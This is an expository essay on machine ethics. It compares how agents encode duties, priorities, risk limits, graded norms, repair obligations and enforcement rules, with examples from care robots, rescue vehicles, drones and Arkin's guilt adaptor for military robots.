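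This choice can be hard to see in a profile. In Drechsler and Plump's reasoner, the field `deliberate_lie` covers only the agent's own lies, so truthfulness has the scope of a side constraint. But the field `endanger_human_life` is true when the agent tells an attacker where his victim is, even though the attacker would do the killing, so protecting life is closer to a goal. The table does not show this difference.

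### How Formal Raising compares two moves

Drechsler and Plump's method, which they call Formal Raising, gives each property a violation test that returns 1 if a move breaks the property and 0 if it doesn't. Each property also has a priority number, and an owner can mark it as hard. To compare two moves, the program works as follows:

1. If one move breaks a hard property and the other breaks none, it chooses the other.
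2. Otherwise, it goes to the highest priority level and counts how many properties at that level each move breaks.
3. If the counts differ, it chooses the move with the lower count and stops. If they are equal, it goes down a level and counts again.
4. If the counts are equal at every level, it reports that the case is underdetermined.

The lie to the attacker breaks no hard property, and neither does the truth, so the levels decide:

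| Level | Property | Tell the truth | Give false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Protection of life | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | Truthfulness | 0 | 1 |

The counts differ at level 100, so the program chooses the lie without checking level 50. Only the order of the levels matters, so 51 and 50 would give the same result. Drechsler and Plump run a similar case in which somebody needs confidential information in an emergency. Avoiding serious harm is at level 90 and privacy at 40, so the program discloses the information.

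When the program reports "underdetermined", another part of the system has to take over. It might ask a person or choose on non-ethical grounds, such as speed. Drechsler and Plump also want developers to collect these cases, because each one shows where the list of properties is too coarse to distinguish two moves.

It is more worrying when the program does reach a decision. Each violation test returns only 1 or 0, so the program counts broken properties without counting the people affected. Suppose an emergency dispatcher can either lie and leave one person in danger, or avoid lying and leave a hundred in danger. Both moves break protection of life once. If nothing else separates them, the program compares them on truthfulness, which has lower priority, and leaves the hundred in danger. Drechsler and Plump call their scheme intentionally simple and mention quantitative risk as a possible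 extension. Without such an extension, the priority on life protects people only when one of the moves endangers nobody.

The counts also depend on how the author divides up the principles. In the published table, each property has its own level, so no count can exceed 1. Suppose a hospital instead puts truthfulness and privacy on the same level. A caller asks whether a patient is on the ward, and refusing to answer would reveal that the patient is there. The assistant can either lie or reveal the patient's presence. Each option violates one property, so the case is underdetermined. A lawyer then replaces truthfulness with two properties, "state no falsehoods" and "create no false beliefs". The lie violates both, so the count is now two to one and the assistant reveals the patient's presence, even though nobody at the hospital has decided that truth matters more than privacy.

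Hard properties cause a different problem, because the program checks them before any priority number. The only one in the published table is non-discrimination, which has priority 80 but still outranks protection of life at 100. Suppose a medicine is often fatal to people of a particular ancestry and there is no time for a genetic test. Withholding it from those patients would count as discrimination, at least on a literal reading, so the program gives it to everyone, even though this endangers life. Drechsler and Plump illustrate the rule with a case where discriminating would only avoid a minor inconvenience, so their example doesn't reveal the problem.

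An owner could fix this by marking protection of life as hard too. Each move would then break a hard property, so the first check wouldn't separate them and protection of life, at level 100, would decide the choice. But the owner has to notice the problem first. Dennis and Fisher recommend using a model checker, which runs a system through every combination of circumstances in a model. They used one on a program that chose emergency landing sites for an uncrewed aircraft. The program ranked harm to people as worst, then harm to animals, then to the aircraft, then to property. The checker confirmed that the program would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. The same technique could find cases in which Drechsler and Plump's program sacrifices a life to follow a lower-priority rule, but only if someone thinks to check for them.

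### When the stakes cross a line

A principle that excludes moves, or that ranks above others, beats any quantity of whatever lies below it. Many philosophers who believe in strict duties think this goes too far when a catastrophe looms. Alexander, in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), describes the compromise that the legal philosopher Michael Moore defends. Nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others. If the number of people at risk grows large enough, though, the act becomes permissible and perhaps even obligatory. This view is known as threshold deontology, and in a profile it could look like this:

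```
if the act would save fewer than 1,000 lives:
    never torture an innocent person
otherwise:
    choose the move with the best consequences
```

Anyone who sets the threshold at 1,000 has to explain why it isn't 900 or 2,000. Alexander has a more basic objection, which *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (Hurd, 2018) describes as the charge that thresholds are additions "having no resonance with the theory that they are saving". If an innocent person's rights forbid torturing him to save 999 people, the theory should explain what happens to those rights when one more person is at risk.

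Alexander also points out that a threshold can produce a strange result. If the threshold is 1,000 and 999 people are in danger, an agent could endanger one more person and then be allowed to kill somebody innocent to save all 1,000. A programmer could block this by not counting anyone the agent had put at risk, but that wouldn't stop a second agent from endangering the extra person.

Some threshold deontologists use a sliding scale, on which a worse act needs a greater catastrophe to justify it. The threshold for stepping on a baby, for example, is much higher than the low threshold for stepping on a snail. A sliding scale is more plausible than a single threshold for every duty, but it makes the view harder to tell apart from a weighted sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that attaches extra weight to what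 the agent herself does.

Defenders can answer part of the objection by noting that people often accept sharp lines where the real boundary is vague. No fact about driving makes 50 kilometres an hour safe and 51 dangerous, but a town still needs a speed limit, and 500 would clearly be wrong. The analogy supports having some number in the file, but it doesn't answer Alexander's question about why rights should give way at all, and a Kantian absolutist will deny that they do.

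A profile could at least make the vagueness explicit. For example, it could forbid the act below 500 lives, permit it above 5,000 and return "undecided" in between, so that a person has to decide. The two new numbers are as arbitrary as the old one, but a small error in either would only change whether the case is referred to a person.

### Small risks that add up

So far, the effects of each move have been certain. Usually, though, a move only *might* harm someone, so a strict prohibition needs a way to handle risk. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes three. The rule could forbid any move with the slightest chance of violating it, but this would allow hardly any moves, since even a drive to the airport might kill a pedestrian. It could forbid only moves that are certain to violate it, but it would then almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain.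 The remaining option is to set a limit on the probability of a violation, such as 5 percent, and forbid any move above it, whatever the benefits.

The trouble with a limit is that acceptable risks add up to unacceptable ones. Suppose two moves each carry a 4 percent chance of harming someone, and the risks are independent:

```
chance that neither harms anyone = 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216
chance of at least one harm      = 1 − 0.9216  = 0.0784
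```

Each move's risk is below the 5 percent limit, but making both moves carries a risk of 7.84 percent. The profile therefore allows either move alone but not both.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) uses this pattern to argue against absolute prohibitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells the example. Two skiers on separate paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who endangers it. The rule permits killing someone who is deliberately attacking others, but never someone who endangers them by accident. A marksman thinks each skier has a chance *p* of being innocent, so the chance that at least one is innocent is 2*p* − *p*². If *p* is 4 percent and the limit on the chance of innocence is 5 percent, the rule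 permits each shot considered separately but forbids the two together, because their combined chance is 7.84 percent.

An absolutist could insist on judging each shot separately. The encyclopedia's reply is a case in which the marksman has only one bullet but can kill both skiers with it. That is a single act with a risk of 7.84 percent, so the rule forbids it. It is hard to believe that the morality of killing two people depends on how many bullets it takes. This matters for software because programmers decide what counts as one move. If a delivery robot's file treats each street crossing as a separate move, the rule may permit every crossing even when the risk of the whole route is unacceptable.

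Huemer states the principle that the limit violates: if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases like a bomb with two wires, where cutting either wire alone makes it safe but cutting both sets it off. The skiers aren't connected in that way, since shooting one doesn't affect whether the other is guilty.

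#### Replies to the argument

The absolutist could apply the limit to everything an agent does, so that the second shot becomes wrong once the first has used up most of the allowance. Huemer tests this reply on criminal trials. In his example, a rule forbids knowingly punishing the innocent, with a limit of 5 percent, and a court convicts only if the chance of innocence is 0.005 percent, a thousand times below the limit. After 1,026 independent convictions at that level of risk, the chance that at least one prisoner is innocent passes 5 percent, and the court has to stop convicting. If the limit applies to each juror separately, two people on the same jury may need different standards of proof because one has served before. A manufacturer would have the same trouble deciding whether its robots share one allowance or have one each.

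Aboodi, Borer and Enoch offer a more promising reply, which is to count the risk to each person separately. No skier faces more than a 4 percent chance of being wrongfully killed, so the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. Likewise, a court may keep convicting people as long as the risk to each defendant stays small. But the same person can face several small risks in turn, and Huemer describes a case that is even harder for this reply.

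He sets the limit at 10 percent and imagines a soldier who can end a just war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian. The soldier can also end it by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a missile, killing a million innocent inhabitants. The rule forbids the shot but not the missile, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10 percent. A limit on the risk to each person is a sensible safeguard for a profile, but this case shows that the profile also needs some limit on total harm.

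The choice of 5 or 10 percent may also seem arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive the limit instead. His example is a man with tickets to a game who can't remember whether he promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. Tarsney treats keeping a promise as better than any ordinary benefit and breaking one as worse than any ordinary loss. If the man made no promise, the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5.

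Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that he promised. Painting then gives him a 50 percent chance of the best possible result, a kept promise, and otherwise a 5. The game gives him a 50 percent chance of 20 and otherwise the worst possible result. Whatever result he aims for, painting is at least as likely as the game to achieve at least that much, and sometimes more likely. A rational person therefore paints. If the chance that he promised is below 50 percent, this argument no longer works, because the game is more likely to yield at least 20.

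This is an elegant way to derive a number, but it depends on treating a kept promise as a supremely good result, not just as the absence of a wrong. The number is also far too high for graver duties. Few people would accept a 49 percent chance of killing an innocent person, which Tarsney's argument doesn't rule out in this simplest case.

Huemer's own solution is to give up infinite weight. If being certain to break a duty counts as 1,000 against a move, then a 4 percent chance of breaking it counts as 40, and two such chances count as 80. The risks add up, and no threshold permits each move alone but forbids the two together. But the prohibition is no longer absolute, since a benefit of 1,001 now justifies a move that is certain to break the duty.

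One variant keeps the prohibition when the killing is certain. The encyclopedia describes a scale on which the value of saving lives rises ever more slowly and never exceeds 100, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Saving any number of lives can't justify a certain killing, but saving enough of them can justify a risk of up to almost 10 percent of killing an innocent person. A programmer could write this in a few lines. But when huge numbers of lives are at stake, saving another thousand adds almost nothing to the score.

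Jackson and Smith's argument is strong against anyone who thinks that an exact limit on each act is a moral truth, but weaker against an engineer who uses the limit as a safety margin and also checks the total. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, defend such numbers in a similar way. They accept that 0.5 looks no better than 0.51 in the abstract, but say that engineers often derive limits from component failure rates and from what is acceptable in a particular use. A file with such numbers can be a good safety file, but it no longer represents the view that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences.

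### Grading compliance

A limit treats a 4.9 percent risk as harmless and a 5.1 percent risk as intolerable. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, replace the line with a scale. Each norm has a score that is zero or more when the agent complies and falls further below zero the worse the violation. The program ignores the positive scores and adds up the violations, each multiplied by the importance of its norm. The total is the deviation. A filter then adjusts whatever action the agent was planning:

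```
choose the action that minimises
    (distance from the planned action)² + strength × deviation
```

Suppose a care robot plans to move along a corridor at 5 km/h, and a norm sets the limit at 3. With a strength of 2, the totals are:

| Speed | Squared distance from plan | 2 × deviation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 km/h | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 km/h | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The filter chooses 4 km/h, so the robot slows down but still breaks the limit. Only a strength of 4 or more would bring it down to 3 km/h. A hard constraint would have given 3 km/h directly, and it would have treated 4 km/h as a violation just like any higher speed.

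Batzorig and colleagues also add up the deviation over time and call the sum "mechanical guilt". The total can reveal problems that a limit on single moves misses, such as a robot that goes slightly too fast every day. But they discount later violations, as utilitarian programs sometimes do with future welfare, which is odd for a record of misconduct. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a violation ten steps after the start adds only about a third as much as the same violation at the start.

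The test used four simulated agents that crossed a shared space to reach their own goals. Without the filter, agents came too close to one another in 18.7 percent of time steps. Norms that covered each agent separately barely helped, lowering the figure to 17.9 percent. Norms for pairs of agents cut it to 3.1 percent, and adding a norm for the whole group brought it to 2.4 percent. The share of completed tasks fell modestly, from 96.4 to 91.5 percent. These results show that the filter can reduce a measurable kind of violation. However, keeping a minimum distance is an easy norm to check, and the test didn't include anything like a lie or a broken promise.

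Grading changes a theory of duty in two ways. The full version of the method maximises the agent's reward minus the deviation times a strength, over a series of steps, so a large enough reward can outweigh a violation. The agent may also commit one violation now to prevent two similar ones later, because this lowers the total deviation. This is what Nozick called a utilitarianism of rights, even if every norm in the file began as a side constraint.

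Kantians will object to the scale itself. Rathje (2024), in *Learning When Not to Measure*, explains that for Kant, human beings have a worth beyond measure, so putting a quantity on a human life is a category error. On this view, assigning a huge weight is as much a mistake as assigning a small one. A utilitarian would object instead that if invading someone's privacy is bad because it makes her unhappy, and the reward already includes her unhappiness, adding the deviation counts that unhappiness twice.

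### Maximising within limits

Makarova and Abbas keep the reward separate from the norms. In one of their examples, a home care robot has to remind someone to take her medication, help her shower and make her breakfast. The robot's reward is higher the sooner it finishes, but the person expects to shower before breakfast on most days and to take her medication after it, and she may want to linger over her coffee. Makarova and Abbas think a single reward that balanced all this would be very hard to design. They write the norms as logical formulas, each with a probability, such as "with a probability of at least 0.85, reach the goal without entering a hazard first".

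The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula, where a policy is a choice of action for every situation. It goes through the situations one at a time and discards any action that would make compliance too unlikely. If any remaining action would earn more than the current choice, it switches to the one that would earn the most. It stops when no single switch would earn more.

The result may not be the best policy, because two switches together might have earned more reward. This weakness reduces the robot's reward but doesn't affect its compliance, which would be worse. In one test, a simulated robot had to cross a small grid under the formula about the hazard. The algorithm found a policy that satisfied the formula but earned less than the best one. Makarova and Abbas then had the algorithm try some actions at random, and at the most successful setting it found the best policy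 in 42 runs out of 100.

No reward can justify violating the formula, so this method is much closer to side constraints than grading is. It also partly solves the problem of accumulating risk, because the probability applies to a whole run rather than a single move. If the formula allowed a 5 percent chance of harm, the robot couldn't take two independent 4 percent risks in the same run, but it could take one in today's run and another in tomorrow's.

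However, the robot is not rewarded for staying well within the limit. If the formula tolerates a 15 percent chance of entering the hazard, a policy with a 14 percent chance beats one with a 1 percent chance whenever its reward is slightly higher. A conscientious person who accepted a small risk of hurting somebody would still try to reduce it. The programmer could add a penalty for risk to the reward, combining a hard constraint with a weight.

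A utilitarian would object that the robot must sometimes pass up the best available outcome to satisfy the formula, while a Kantian would object to the justification for obeying the formula. Makarova and Abbas use a logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism, in which an agent ought to bring about whatever would result from acting optimally. Each norm therefore implies a second, hidden reward, which the agent would maximise by complying. The algorithm never calculates this reward, so a Kantian could use the algorithm and still reject the logic's explanation of why the robot should obey.

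## Violations and repair actions

A formula that tolerates a 5 percent chance of harm will sometimes lead to harm, so a profile also needs instructions for what to do when that happens. Suppose a delivery robot has promised Omar his lunch at noon and finds an injured cyclist on the way. It may still keep the promise by calling a second robot to carry the lunch. If no other robot is free and it stays with the cyclist, the lunch arrives at one o'clock, and the robot can only tell Omar what happened, apologise and refund him.

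Both responses are repair actions, but they need different information. To change the plan in time, the robot needs a forecast that it will break the promise. To make amends afterwards, it needs a record of what it did and whom it let down.

### What a justified breach leaves behind

Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, gives a classic account of why people owe amends. He lists several prima facie duties, which are considerations that settle what a person should do unless a weightier one opposes them. They include keeping promises, helping people, not injuring them, and reparation, which rests on "a previous wrongful act". For Ross, the earlier wrong is itself a reason to make amends. A pure scoring rule leaves this reason out because it scores only the effects of the actions now available. A utilitarian company would refund Omar if refunds kept customers' trust and made its robots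 more punctual.

Omar's case is harder because the robot was right to stay with the cyclist. Ross thinks that a person who rightly breaks a promise to relieve someone's distress still recognises a prima facie duty to keep it. In *The Right and the Good*, he adds that she feels compunction, though not shame, and ought to make it up to the promisee somehow. This further duty comes from the outweighed promise, not from any wrongdoing. A profile should therefore record why the robot broke a duty, not just that it did, since Omar may deserve an explanation either way but an admission of fault only if the robot acted wrongly.

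The philosopher Bernard Williams thought modern moral theories neglected what is left over when one obligation overrides another, which philosophers now call the moral remainder. In a 1965 paper, he argued that conflicting obligations are unlike conflicting beliefs, because someone who discovers that one of two beliefs is false drops it, while an overridden obligation can persist as regret. Fives (2024) finds that Williams contrasts modern theories with Greek ethics most starkly when he discusses Agamemnon, the king who sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Even if Agamemnon had to do it, a verdict of "allowed" would leave out most of what matters about the act.

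A programmer could add a field for what the agent still owes, but it would record only obligations that somebody can fulfil, and Agamemnon can't compensate his daughter. Williams would probably have distrusted the rest of the profile too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he considered ethical life too untidy for any systematic theory.

Margaret Urban Walker's *Moral Repair* (2006) focuses on the relationship that a wrong has damaged. She describes repair as restoring people's trust in one another and in their shared standards, which usually requires the wrongdoer to accept responsibility and acknowledge the harm. An automatic refund with no explanation would cover the cost of Omar's lunch but leave him unsure whether to rely on the robot tomorrow. The robot may also be unable to take responsibility in Walker's sense. If so, the "apologise"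 line should name someone at the company.

### Duties that begin with a breach

The duty to apologise to Omar is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that takes effect only when the agent has broken another duty. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that simple logics of obligation can't handle such duties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains the problem with a promise to help a friend on Friday. You always see this friend on Saturdays, and four statements seem to be true together:

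1. You ought to keep your promise.
2. It ought to be that, if you keep your promise, you don't apologise.
3. If you don't keep your promise, you ought to apologise.
4. You don't keep your promise.

Standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of duty, has an operator O that means "it ought to be that". The four statements become:

```
1.  O(keep)
2.  O(keep → not apologise)
3.  not keep → O(apologise)
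4.  not keep
```

Lines 1 and 2 together imply that you ought not to apologise. Lines 3 and 4 imply that you ought to. An axiom of the logic rules out opposite obligations, so the four lines contradict each other, although the English sentences don't. The contradiction arises because "ought" in this logic means roughly "true in every ideal world". In an ideal world you keep your promise and have nothing to apologise for, so the logic cannot express what you should do in the next best world. The mistake could be serious in a program, because a contradiction in ordinary logic implies every statement, including "every move is obligatory".

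Neither deleting the axiom nor rewriting line 3 solves the problem. Without the axiom, the two opposite obligations remain, and in these logics one such conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. Rewriting line 3 as O(not keep → apologise) adds nothing, because the new line already follows from line 1, as does "it ought to be that, if you don't keep your promise, you set fire to your friend's car". The original four lines also imply that you ought to keep your promise *and* apologise for breaking it, which logicians call the pragmatic oddity.

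José Carmo and Andrew Jones, whose logic Singh used for the universal-law formula, remove the contradiction by separating ideal obligations from actual ones. Your ideal obligation is to keep your promise and not apologise, but once you have decided to break it, your actual obligation is to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which obligation should guide action, and that the two seem to be of the same kind, in force at different times.

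A programmer can make direct use of that last point:

```
until Friday ends:
    owe help to friend
if Friday ends without help:
    record the broken promise
    owe apology to friend
```

The first duty expires when the second begins, so the program never holds both. Timing doesn't help when both duties apply at once. In a well-known example, a cottage should have no fence, but if it has one, the fence should be white. The program needs some way to rank no fence as best, a white fence next and any other fence worst.

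A repair rule is also hard to test, since an agent that behaves well may never trigger it. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a test in which a simulated agent had a duty to reach a checkpoint but could slip towards a playground. The researchers forced it to go the wrong way, then verified that it had acquired a new duty to return to the start with a probability of at least 60 percent and try again.

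Sometimes someone other than the violator must make the repair. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) points out that if a notified body, an organisation that assesses AI products, fails to meet its obligations under the Act, the authority that supervises it can acquire a new obligation. The robot that let Omar down can't issue refunds without the company's permission, so the repair rule needs a field for who must act. Even recent formal work often leaves out violations and repair. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026), which develops a logic for how actions create duties, leaves marking violations and duties of reparation to future work.

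### Changing the plan

In most published work, repair happens before a rule is violated. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Héctor Muñoz-Avila, David Aha and Paola Rizzo simulated a rescue vehicle whose user orders it to save one particular person. The vehicle can carry two people and may meet others on the way who need help. The program rewrites its list of remaining tasks whenever a moral rule gives it reason to, and the researchers call each rewrite a repair.

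Of the five agents compared, the amoral agent drives straight to its assigned victim and ignores everything else. The deontic agent also pursues only its assigned victim, but before each step it checks whether another step would lead to a better state according to its norm, which is to keep out of hazard zones. If so, it replaces that one step and keeps the rest of the plan unchanged.

The utilitarian agent looks for other victims nearby and outside the hazard zones. It compares its present state with the state it would be in after picking one of them up, using this score:

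```
score(state) = 100 × people rescued + 50 × people on board
               − 100 × people dead − hazard exposure − time
```

If the score would rise, the agent goes to that victim first and then rebuilds the rest of its plan. The combined agent does the same but keeps out of hazard zones. The dutiful agent also checks that it can still reach the assigned victim in time after the detour, and it makes at most one such detour per mission.

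Each agent ran through the same 1,000 random scenarios on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with five victims and five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells. The agent had to pick up a victim within 45 units of time, and it considered detours only to people within five cells. An ordinary step took one unit. In one version of the experiment, a step into a hazard zone took six units, and in the other it took one, though it still counted as a violation of the norm. The results without the time penalty were:

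| Agent | Makes detours | Avoids hazards | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | If the score rises | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | 81.1% |
| Combined | If the score rises | Yes | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | If the score rises and the assigned victim can still be saved | Yes | 81.1% |

With the penalty, the amoral agent's rate fell to 72.6 percent because its shortcuts through hazards now took so long that some victims died. The deontic and dutiful agents stayed at about 81 percent, and the utilitarian agent had the lowest rate.

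The utilitarian rule can make the vehicle an unreliable rescuer because it looks only as far as the next pick-up, a limit that isn't inherent to utilitarianism. Suppose the vehicle is on its way to John, the assigned victim, when it detects Sheila five steps away over clear ground. Picking her up earns 50 points and the drive loses 5, so the score rises by 45 and the vehicle turns aside. John may die as a result, which would subtract 100 points, but the calculation stops before his death. Almost any victim within range will trigger a detour in this way.

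A utilitarian would add up the whole mission. In the researchers' illustration, the detour to Sheila costs John his life, while the dutiful agent saves John and then has time for a third victim, Max. If the vehicle that turns aside saves only Sheila, the final scores, leaving out time and hazards, are:

```
Sheila rescued, John and Max dead  = 100 − 200 = −100
John and Max rescued, Sheila dead  = 200 − 100 =  100
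```

A vehicle that maximised the final score would therefore drive to John. The experiment supports this reading. Without the time penalty, the dutiful agent rescued 1.540 people per mission and the combined agent 1.361, although they differ only in the check on the assigned victim and the limit of one detour. The check made up for some of the rule's short-sightedness.

The assigned-task rate is also an odd measure of a utilitarian's success. To a utilitarian, John's life counts for no more than Sheila's, and the user's order matters only through its effects, for example if dispatchers can't coordinate vehicles that change their plans. Ross would side with the dutiful agent here, because he holds that when keeping a promise and helping a stranger would do equal good, we should keep the promise. But the dutiful agent would also leave two strangers to die if saving them meant losing John,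 and Ross would want to weigh that case.

The deontic norm also makes some rescues fail. No two cells on the grid are more than 38 steps apart, so without the penalty a vehicle that ignores hazards always reaches its victim within 45 units. Vehicles that avoid hazards fail almost one time in five. Five randomly placed zones of that size would cover about 18 percent of the grid on average, so many of the people these vehicles failed to save were probably inside a hazard zone. This would also explain most of the gap between the utilitarian and combined agents. If so, the hazard-avoiding vehicle leaves people in a fire or flood because of a rule about where to drive. A priority order with life at the top would have prevented this.

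None of the five agents responds to a violation. The program counts each entry into a hazard zone, but the count doesn't trigger any action. When a vehicle abandons John, it doesn't report this to the user, who might have been able to send another vehicle.

### Exceptions, fallbacks and an enforcer

SLEEC rules, named for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns they cover, let a programmer write some repairs in advance. Each rule has a default and a list of exceptions. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, give the example of a firefighting drone:

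```
WHEN cameraStart THEN soundAlarm
UNLESS personNearby IN WHICH CASE goHome
UNLESS temperature > 35.0
```

The drone normally sounds an alarm when its camera starts. If somebody is nearby, it flies home instead, because a loud alarm next to a person is antisocial. If the temperature is also above 35 degrees Celsius, which suggests a fire, the rule requires nothing and the drone carries on with its mission. The program checks the temperature exception only if somebody is nearby, so the alarm still sounds when it is hot and nobody is near.

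The same researchers built an enforcer for such rules, described in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026). It runs alongside a robot's ordinary software, checks the current conditions against the rules and overrides the robot's planned tasks when a rule requires something else. They wrote nine rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes through exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. One of them works like this:

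```
if the patient has stopped exercising: wait a minute, then show another exercise
    unless she has done too few repetitions: encourage her
        unless the robot has encouraged her before: ask what she wants to do
            unless the exercises have hurt her: stop the session and call a nurse
```

The order of the exceptions is meant to keep the robot's response proportionate, but it can cause the program to miss an injury. If a patient hurts her knee on the last repetition, she has already done the expected number, so the first exception doesn't apply and the program never reaches the one about injuries. A minute later, the robot shows her the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's main software, rather than these rules, should deal with severe problems.

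To test the enforcer, the researchers generated 750 cases with random conditions and fed them to a small wheeled robot in place of its sensor readings. The enforcer's output matched the obligation implied by the rules in every case. The average delay was 76.1 milliseconds, of which evaluating the rules took under 2. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it became a problem only in artificial rule sets far larger than any the researchers expect in practice. They also demonstrated the exercise rule on a humanoid robot.

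These good results show that the software applies the rules as written. The case of the injured knee would have counted as a success, because the expected answer came from the same rules. The test also skipped the classification step, in which a real robot has to work out whether somebody is in pain. To check the rules themselves, the researchers interviewed four academics who had published on SLEEC. One suggested a rule for patients who complain of tiredness, and another helped rewrite the privacy rule, but none was a patient or a nurse at such a centre.

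An "unless" clause removes the original duty, so it leaves nothing to make up for. Suppose Omar's robot has the rule "deliver on time, unless somebody is injured, in which case help". When it stays with the injured cyclist, it follows the rule, so no violation triggers an apology. The programmer would have to add the apology to the exception. A profile that ranks helping the injured above punctuality would produce the same action but could still record a broken promise. This design fits Ross's view much better.

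De Sanctis and colleagues do note in a table which principles each clause gives up. For instance, starting a session with the door open counts against privacy, even when the patient has agreed to it because the room is hot. But the enforcer chooses its actions based only on the conditions, so the table helps the designers but doesn't affect what the robot does.

SLEEC rules can express true contrary-to-duty obligations in another way. One rule requires the robot to gently wake a sleeping patient at mealtimes "within 5 minutes otherwise alert nurse". The robot must alert the nurse only if it fails to wake the patient in time. The deadline has passed by then, so the two duties don't conflict as they do in Chisholm's puzzle. The prototype on the humanoid robot doesn't yet implement such time limits.

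### A variable called guilt

An older system, the "ethical adaptor" for military robots, did respond to harm after a strike had gone wrong. The roboticists Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam presented it in 2009. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes how it works with the ethical governor, a component that acts before a strike and blocks any that would break its rules. In one simulation, the governor stopped an aircraft from attacking enemy soldiers at a funeral because a cemetery is a protected site.

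One design for an armed robot keeps a number called guilt, which rises when a strike does more damage than the robot predicted or when an operator criticises the robot. Each class of weapon has a guilt threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons. When guilt passes a threshold, the robot can no longer use that class for the rest of the mission. If guilt reaches a set maximum, the robot can't use any weapons, but it may still do reconnaissance. Guilt can't fall during a mission, but an operator can override the restrictions and take responsibility for doing so.

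In the main example, an uncrewed helicopter bombs a target and expects no civilian harm. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The adaptor adds:

```
0.75 × (2 deaths × 1
        + 1 level of unexpected deaths × 50
        + 1 level of unexpected damage × 25)
= 0.75 × 77 = 57.75
```

That is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter then attacks a second target with missiles and kills more civilians than predicted. This brings it to the maximum of 100, which disables its remaining weapons. Arkin and colleagues chose all these values arbitrarily to demonstrate the idea, and the system ran only in simulation.

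Most of the guilt in this formula comes from the robot's failure to predict the harm, which adds 56.25 points, while the two deaths themselves add 1.5. If the robot had expected both the deaths and the damage to the building, and the target had been important enough to permit them, guilt would have risen by only 1.5. The factor of 0.75 reflects the importance of the mission. On a vital mission it drops to 0.5, and the same strike adds 38.5 points in total. Guilt therefore falls as the justification gets stronger, whereas Williams argued in discussing Agamemnon that a strong justification can leave the remainder as heavy as ever.

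Arkin and colleagues state that the robot doesn't feel guilt, so the useful comparison is with what guilt does. Emotion Researcher's *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt* explains that people typically feel guilty about particular past acts for which they take responsibility. The adaptor likewise responds to what the robot has done and changes what it does next. But it adds everything into a single total, so a value of 57.75 could mean that the robot killed two people or that its operator criticized it a lot.

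The adaptor also does not respond to the people harmed. *Guilt for nonhumans* connects guilt with confession, apology and compensation for injured parties. The adaptor omits the urge towards restitution that is part of the psychological model Arkin and colleagues adapted. A person's guilt may also ease once she has made amends, but the robot cannot lower its guilt value through its actions.

IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* objects that programmed guilt begins to work only after a weapon has caused an atrocity. That is true, but human guilt also comes late, and the governor is meant to act beforehand. The adaptor's main merit is that it takes the means of doing the most damage away from a robot whose predictions have just proved wrong. Like an electrical fuse, it can give this protection without feeling guilt.

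In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to extend the work to compassion and remorse in robots that look after children or old people. Switching off such a robot's abilities would often be the wrong response to a violation. If a robot drops a man while lifting him out of bed, disabling its arms may prevent another fall but leaves him on the floor. He needs help first, then an account of what happened and perhaps compensation.

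A simple list would serve this purpose better than a total. For Omar, it might read:

```
person     Omar
breach     lunch one hour late
reason     stayed with an injured cyclist
owed       explanation, refund
done       explanation
```

The robot can keep such a list without having feelings, and each entry records what it still has to do and for whom. Deciding when to close an entry is harder. If the robot closes it as soon as the refund goes through, it treats the matter as a payment, so care ethicists would want it to ask Omar first.

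## One refusal of medicine under three profiles

When a patient refuses her medicine, a care robot has to respond before anyone knows whether harm will follow. It can accept the refusal, remind her again or notify a doctor. Machine ethicists have used versions of this case since 2006, when Anderson and colleagues described MedEthEx, a medical adviser program. They had also built Jeremy, a utilitarian program.

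MedEthEx advises a health worker whose patient, a competent adult, has turned down a treatment. The worker can accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The choice involves three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's right to decide for herself (autonomy). Each option gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. For preventing harm, for example, −2 means the option will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented.

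Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient sufficiently understands the illness and what will happen without treatment, and is sufficiently free of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

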